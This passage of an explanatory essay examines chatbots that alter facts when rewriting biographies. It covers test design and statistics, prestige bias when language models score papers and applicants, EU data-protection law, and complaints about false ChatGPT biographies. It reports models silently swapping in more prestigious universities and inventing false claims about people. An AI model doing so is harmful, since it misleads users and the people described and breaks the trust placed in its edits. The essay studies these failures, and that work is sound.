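where *t_j* is its typicality and *s_j* its status score. If *a* and *b* are both zero, the chatbot picks at random. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, it picks universities in proportion to how common they are. A positive *a* means that it favours the more prestigious of two equally common names. With *a* = 0.02, for example, a university 50 points higher on the scale is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to be picked. The estimates of *a* and *b* are only reliable if the pool contains enough universities that are prestigious but rare or common but ordinary.

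Experiments outside biography show why typicality needs its own score. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question whose right answer is Marie de' Medici. The model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, whose Wikipedia page has far more views. Both women were queens of France as wives of Henry IV, so the wrong answer is better known but no higher in rank. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) studied questions about which of two things is larger, such as mountains. It recorded whether the larger one was also the more popular, and it balanced the pairs so that a model couldn't do well just by choosing the more famous name.

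### Real and fictional people

With fictional people, a researcher can choose every fact and be sure that the model has not memorised the person. *SynthBio*, an early dataset of this kind by Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021), contains 2,249 fact lists about fictional people and 4,692 biographies based on them. A language model wrote the drafts, and people corrected or discarded them. The team aimed to divide the fictional people equally among eight occupations, including scientist, writer, spy and mountaineer, and to balance men, women and non-binary people.

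The team wanted to stop models from relying on memory. Their language model could produce some accurate facts about a real person from Wikipedia when given only that person's name and a few sample biographies. It has no such facts to recall about an invented person.

A model with no training data about Ruth Hallam has still learned general patterns about people, such as which universities usually appear in chemists' biographies. That is enough to cause the changes in the Hull and Oxford example. SynthBio itself shows signs of such patterns. Yuan and colleagues report that it has too many Western institutions and awards, and that it includes a Korean man who served in the US military. In the dataset, 5.1% of people have a PhD, compared with about 2% of the US population.

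This makes SynthBio a poor source of texts for a test of substitution. A model is unlikely to change facts that are already typical of a similar model's output. The dataset has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on it. It would be better to draw each university at random from the four kinds and have people write the sentences around it.

The test still needs real people, to show what happens when the model has learned something about the person in training. If a chatbot changes facts equally often for real and fictional people, the cause is probably general patterns it has learned about people. If it changes fewer facts for famous people, what it learned about those individuals may be keeping the facts correct. Little-known volunteers are especially useful because they resemble most users and can confirm their own degrees.

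### A full experiment

The following plan would cover these questions for one model.

| Part of the experiment | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fictional people | 2,400, divided equally among the four kinds of university and three professions: law, medicine and academia |
| Universities | 20 for each combination of kind and profession, so each appears in ten biographies |
| Names | two versions of every biography, one with a woman's name and one with a man's |
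| Instructions | "proofread", "paraphrase", "improve" and "make this more impressive" |
| Rewrites of fictional people | 2,400 × 2 × 4 = 19,200 |
| Real people | 300 volunteers × 4 instructions = 1,200 rewrites |

The two versions of a biography form a counterfactual pair, so a consistent difference between their rewrites must come from the name. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) used pairs like this for biographies of students. In one pair, both versions described a debate club president who had completed an internship, and only the name and pronouns differed. Biographies without pronouns would isolate the effect of the name. Each group needs many names, matched for popularity and perceived age, because a poorly chosen set can introduce differences of age or religion, as the earlier results on invented people show. A third version with only initials would show whether the chatbot upgrades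 men, downgrades women or does both. A test of race would need more sets of names.

The four instructions range from "proofread", which gives no permission to change a fact, to "make this more impressive", which practically invites flattery. If the chatbot changes no universities under the first and many under the second, the request matters more than the chatbot's memory does. If the rates are similar, the wording of the request is a poor explanation for the changes. A substitution counts as an error under all four instructions, because even a user who asks for something more impressive has not asked for a false degree.

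Each rewrite should start in a new conversation, because an earlier answer can affect a later one. The report should also give the exact model version, settings and date.

Two further checks test the method itself. In the first, the researcher runs the same model twice on the same texts and compares the two batches as if they came from different models, so any systematic difference is a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test and builds on an earlier method that also used cases with a known effect. In the second, the researcher plants known upgrades and downgrades in copies of the source texts and checks whether the analysis detects both equally well.

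The researcher should also decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter. Without that limit, a researcher who finds no difference can't tell whether the chatbot is fair or the sample was too small.

### How many rewrites are enough

Changed universities are probably rare, so the experiment has to be large. To compare two groups with substitution rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of independent rewrites in each group is

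*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

| Rates to distinguish | Independent rewrites per group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
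| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The planned experiment has 2,400 rewrites for each gender under each instruction, which is just enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%. If the rates are nearer 0.1%, it is far too small to compare men with women. A small pilot would help show whether the rates are that low. A result of zero would still be useful, because if none of 2,400 independent rewrites changes a university, the true rate is probably below about 3 / 2,400, or 0.13%.

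Testing the direction of the changes takes more rewrites, because only substitutions show a direction. Distinguishing a 65% share of upgrades from an expected 50% takes about 85 substitutions. At a substitution rate of 1%, getting that many requires about 8,500 rewrites. The experiment would have to pool the results from its four instructions to reach that number, so it could not reliably compare the direction of errors under each one.

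Counterfactual pairs can reduce the number of biographies needed. McNemar's test, which is included in the software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), uses only the pairs in which the two versions had different outcomes. Suppose each of 2,300 biographies has one version with a woman's name and one with a man's, and the chatbot changes the university in 46 of the women's versions and 23 of the men's. If 15 biographies were changed in both versions, the test ignores them and compares the 31 changed only in the woman's version with the 8 changed only in the man's. That is much clearer evidence of a gender difference than 46 against 23. Pairing helps very little if the chatbot changes different biographies in each version.

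### Repeated rewrites of one biography

It is tempting to reach 2,300 by rewriting 100 biographies 23 times each. But if a biography contains a university that the chatbot tends to misread, many of its 23 rewrites will have the same error. With *m* rewrites of each biography, the effective sample size is roughly

total rewrites / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between rewrites of the same biography. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,300 rewrites are worth only 2,300 / 12, or about 190 independent ones, and the true margin of error is about 3.5 times what a simple calculation gives. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 720.

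Errors of this size occur in published work. Chandrahas, citing Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), notes that correct margins can be more than three times as wide as those usually reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites another finding that typical standard errors are 40–60% too small.

The standard remedy is to resample whole biographies. A program draws 2,400 biographies at random from the 2,400 in the study, allowing repeats, and takes all the rewrites of each. It recalculates the result from that sample, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. The two versions of a counterfactual pair have to be drawn together, along with their rewrites under all four instructions.

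Biographies that name the same university are also related, because a chatbot that confuses Miami University in Ohio with the University of Miami might do so in all ten biographies that mention the Ohio school. The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation with each university as one unit and report the wider of the two margins.

An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how far each cluster of related texts differs from the average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one for comparing several chatbots on the same items. It notes that a single estimate of similarity within clusters is only an approximation when some clusters are much more uniform than others. Resampling is safer here because that could easily happen if the chatbot gets a few biographies wrong every time and most of them right every time.

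Having the chatbot rewrite each biography two or three times is still worthwhile, because it shows whether a user could fix an error by asking again and gives a first estimate of ρ. Beyond that, new biographies add more information than further rewrites of the old ones.

### Many comparisons at once

With five models, four instructions and three professions, the experiment allows 60 comparisons between men and women. At the usual 5% threshold, three of them would look significant on average even if no model treated men and women differently. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 95%. A paper could then report a chance result as a finding, for example that one model upgrades male lawyers when asked to paraphrase.

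Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest of the 60 p-values with 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008, the next with 0.05 / 59, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a first search for differences. Wapman and colleagues used it for their comparisons across 107 academic fields.

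A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions, he corrected for all 36 possible pairs, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. The correction also has to cover every scale the researcher tried, because trying three university rankings with four measures gives 12 chances to find a lean toward prestige.

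It is better to choose one main test in advance. For example, the test could pool all professions and compare the share of upward changes under "improve" with the share in a simulation that draws common names more often. The other comparisons can then suggest what to test next on new biographies.

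## What a changed credential does to later decisions and to reliability

A biography that names the wrong university can do more harm than one that gives the wrong start date for a job, which rarely matters much. Employers, editors and committees judge people partly by where they studied or work, and the scores that language models give applicants or papers also depend partly on these affiliations.

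### Identical papers from different universities

*Prestige over merit* tested this with ten research articles from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the researchers prompted GPT-4o mini to act as the journal's editor and as a specialist reviewer. They replaced the real authors with one of 40 invented names and one of four universities. These were Harvard, Stanford, and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times for every combination of paper, name and university. Versions of the same paper differed only in the author details.

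The prompts asked for quality scores from 1 to 100 and for decisions about rejection. Papers from the less prestigious universities scored about 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer. The editor's penalty remained significant in the physical, biological and social sciences after correction for multiple comparisons. The reviewer also recommended rejecting these papers slightly more often (7.2% versus 6.7%), but that difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

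A 1% penalty is less than one point on this scale. A wrong date would probably matter even less. When Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score résumés, each year of age added about 0.04 points out of 100, so a graduation date would have to be wrong by about 20 years to have the same effect. The comparison is rough because one task scored papers and the other scored job applicants.

Averaged over the four universities, the author's gender and race changed the scores by 0.3% at most. But a less prestigious university lowered the reviewer's scores by an extra 0.6% for women compared with men, and raised the rate of recommendations to reject by an extra 1.6 percentage points. With this model, falsely upgrading the author's university would therefore have helped a woman's paper more than a man's.

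All ten papers were good enough for *PNAS*, so few were close to rejection. The researchers expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers, but they didn't test any. They also had no human reviewers judge the same papers, so the audit can't show whether people would have been swayed more or less than the model. Prestige can sway human reviewers too. The paper cites a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding the authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. It also cites an audit of nine language models that found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions, so the result is probably not limited to GPT-4o mini.

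### MIT, Guayaquil and three names

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* tested how models score applicants instead of papers. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B scored applicants from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, which covered scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and public policy proposals. The name and university changed while the credentials stayed the same. The models gave 1,440 scores in total.

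| What the researchers varied | Version | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| University | MIT | 7.76 |
| University | University of Chile | 7.57 |
| University | National University of Colombia | 7.58 |
| University | University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | 7.46 |
| Name | John Smith | 7.54 |
| Name | Juan Carlos Rodriguez | 7.61 |
| Name | Omar Al-Hassan | 7.63 |

The gap between MIT and Guayaquil was 0.297 points (95% confidence interval 0.175 to 0.422) and ran in the same direction for all four models. Nearly two-thirds of it was between MIT and Chile. Chile and Colombia were level, although Chile ranks higher, so this looks more like a bonus for MIT than a steady reward for rank. MIT was the only American university in this experiment, and the paper's separate test of prestige against country suggests that location accounts for part of the gap.

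The largest gap between names was 0.094 points, in favour of Omar Al-Hassan over John Smith, but its interval (−0.015 to 0.204) includes zero. The experiment used only one man's name for each origin and no women's names, which is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that developers' training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name. The experiment does show that an audit that varies only names can miss a bias toward universities.

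Another experiment in the paper varied the journal in which the applicant had published. *Nature* added 1.94 points compared with an obscure open-access journal that the paper's first author edits, while MIT added 0.34 compared with Guayaquil. Few pairs of journals would be more extreme, and a journal is arguably better evidence about a researcher's work than a university is. Still, a rewrite that upgraded a publication could influence a score far more than one that upgraded a degree. MIT also added more for applicants with the obscure journal (0.53 points) than for those with *Nature* (0.15), perhaps because scores near 8 had less room to rise.

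The effect of an extra 0.3 points depends on how close the applicants' scores are. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point and the top 10% get interviews, adding 0.3 points to a randomly chosen applicant's score raises the chance of an interview from 10% to about 16%. If the standard deviation is half a point, the chance rises to about 25%.

### When the university is real evidence

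One defence of the models is that a person's university can be evidence of the quality of their work. Selective universities screen their students, and well-funded laboratories may do more careful work. An evaluator who knows little else about someone could reasonably give their university some weight.

*Prestige over merit* replies that its manuscripts were identical, so the affiliation carried no information about their quality. The researchers knew this, but the model saw one paper at a time and couldn't check whether the laboratory had collected its data properly. A careful human in that position might also trust Harvard a little more. The experiment shows that the model's scores depend on prestige. Determining whether they depend on it too much would require data on how well affiliation predicts quality once the evaluator has read the paper.

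The defence is stronger for some decisions than for others. In the factorial experiment that separated prestige from country, prestige had its largest estimated effect, 0.278 points, on business loans, where the paper argues that it deserves no weight. But the estimates for the five kinds of decision are too imprecise to rank with confidence.

Changing a credential is unjustified however much or little universities predict. Even if they predict nothing, the person with the false degree benefits from a prejudice. The more they predict, the more a careful evaluator relies on the degree and is misled when it is false.

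### When one model upgrades and another rewards

An applicant might use a chatbot to polish a résumé that an employer then scores with another model. If the chatbot changes Framingham State to MIT, the résumé may get a higher score because of the error, even if neither the applicant nor the employer intended that.

In *Prestige over merit*, GPT-4.1 nano wrote CVs for the same invented authors, but the researchers never gave those CVs to the model that scored the papers. Guilbeault and colleagues had a model score résumés it had written, but they were comparing age and gender. Takano's LLM judge gave higher scores to résumés with more invented qualifications, but Takano didn't isolate the effect of changed universities. These studies support the two steps separately but don't measure their combined effect.

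A rough calculation suggests that the average effect would be small. If a chatbot upgraded 1% of applicants' universities and each upgrade added 0.3 points, the average applicant would gain 0.003 points. But all of the gain would go to one applicant in a hundred, possibly at the expense of someone with an accurate résumé. The upgraded applicant could also suffer if a background check later found that the university never awarded the degree.

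The generated CVs also suggest that one wrong university could lead to further errors. GPT-4.1 nano gave academics at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and it gave them tenure (a permanent post) far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

### How small error rates add up

If a biography contains *n* facts and each has an independent chance *p* of being changed, then

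P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a chatbot has an independent 1% chance of getting each of a biography's 15 facts wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, which is roughly one biography in seven.

| Chance of changing each fact | 5 facts | 15 facts | 30 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |

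The 1% error rate is an assumption, and errors are unlikely to be independent. If a changed university usually brings a changed city and degree, the same number of errors will be spread over fewer biographies. If biographies averaged 0.15 errors each and errors always came in threes, only 5% of biographies would contain any. The share can't exceed 15%, and would reach that only if no biography had more than one error, so the 14% is close to the worst case for a 1% rate.

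Repeated editing makes errors more likely, because each rewrite can change facts that earlier ones left intact. If a text contains 15 facts and each rewrite has a 1% chance of changing each fact, about 53% of texts would contain an error after five rewrites, assuming no later rewrite restored the original. To keep 99% of single rewrites of such a text free of errors, a chatbot could change only about one fact in 1,500.

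### Why a plausible error gets through

Readers tend to check what surprises them. When a chatbot replaces a fact with a more typical one, the biography becomes less surprising, so a reader who relies on surprise to decide what to check will probably miss the error. The same reader may question a true but unusual fact, such as a prominent surgeon's degree from a little-known college, and could even "correct" it.

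Takano's study provides some indirect evidence for this. Its human reviewer caught every invented identity but missed many other unsupported claims. An invented name at the top of an anonymous résumé stands out more than an ordinary-looking duty added to the middle of a job description. But the study didn't vary how plausible the errors were. A direct test would plant typical and odd errors of equal seriousness in biographies and compare how many of each kind readers found.

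Public complaints are also a poor guide to which errors are common, because people are much more likely to report a chatbot that falsely calls them a murderer than one that says their degree is slightly better than it is.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and must be able to show that it complies. The accuracy requirement makes no exception for flattering errors and sets no permitted error rate. What counts as inaccurate depends partly on the purpose of the data, so one could argue that a recruitment file needs more care than a party invitation.

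The same European Union regulation also lets the person described have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, which could help when a summary leaves out something important. They can have the use of a disputed fact restricted while the controller checks it. The controller must pass any correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

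These rights are easy to apply to a stored biography, because an employer can open the file and change the university back. They are much harder to apply to a model's learned memory. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how the regulator settled a complaint about access to data held by OpenAI. OpenAI said that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone.

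It is also unsettled whether every false statement about a real person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen says it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A wrong degree in an ordinary biography appears factual, so it would probably count.

### Complaints about false biographies

The complaint closest to the subject of changed credentials comes from Poland. Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography and got a partly false one. He writes that OpenAI never gave him a comprehensible account of the data it held and at one point tried to comply by blocking output about him. In May 2025, Newman (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* that the Polish regulator was close to a decision.

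The privacy organisation noyb has brought two other cases. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not prevent the error. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the case reached a complaints unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

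The other case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two of his children. In its complaint, noyb (2025) accepts that a newer model with web search may be less likely to repeat the accusation, but still wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model. Ireland has taken over this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing the complaint.

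A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes is probably not enough to satisfy EU data protection law. A taskforce of European regulators found OpenAI's transparency measures helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). Courts have given little guidance so far. The Court of Rome annulled an Italian order against OpenAI in March 2026, but it ruled only on jurisdiction and didn't examine the alleged violations (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

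The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on subjects such as mathematics and history but had never assessed the general accuracy of their output about people. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices all found accuracy violations under their own laws, though the British Columbia finding covers only output that someone used to make a decision about the person it described, or that someone passed to another organisation. OpenAI disagreed with most of the report. It has since retired both models and added tests that ask for biographies of notable people, but those tests don't measure how accurate its models are about private individuals.

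All these cases concern what a chatbot generates from memory. An editor or employer who has a chatbot rewrite a biography and keeps the result would normally also have a duty of accuracy.

### Checks before anyone relies on a biography

A person who has a chatbot rewrite their biography should list the universities, degrees, employers, job titles and prizes in the original before reading the new version, then check that each one is still there. Reading only for sense is likely to miss a plausible substitution. Even after several rounds of editing, they should compare the latest version with the original, not with the previous version. If a chatbot invents a biography without being given a text to rewrite, it is worth saving the prompt, the answer, the model's name and the date before asking the company for a correction. The company may block the information instead of correcting it, and OpenAI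 acts only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person who asks.

An editor with 40 speaker biographies should check all of them. At the assumed rate of 14%, five or six would contain an error, but a random sample of ten would have no errors about 22% of the time. If time is short, the editor should prioritize universities, job titles, awards and publications over start dates. The speakers should also approve the final text.

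Recruiters are safest working from the applicant's own document, not a machine-written summary of it. If a model scores applications, the recruiter can remove the universities first, as *Prestige over merit* recommends for peer review. A false university can't raise the score if the model never sees it. The paper considers this more reliable than telling a model to be fair, which other studies found to have unstable effects. But deleting the name may not be enough. GPT-4o mini could identify who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts, and a résumé that mentions a campus newspaper could similarly reveal the university.

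If the university matters for the job, a recruiter can confirm the degree with the institution before considering it. If the degree is false, the recruiter should ask for the applicant's earlier drafts before assuming fraud, because a chatbot may have changed it.
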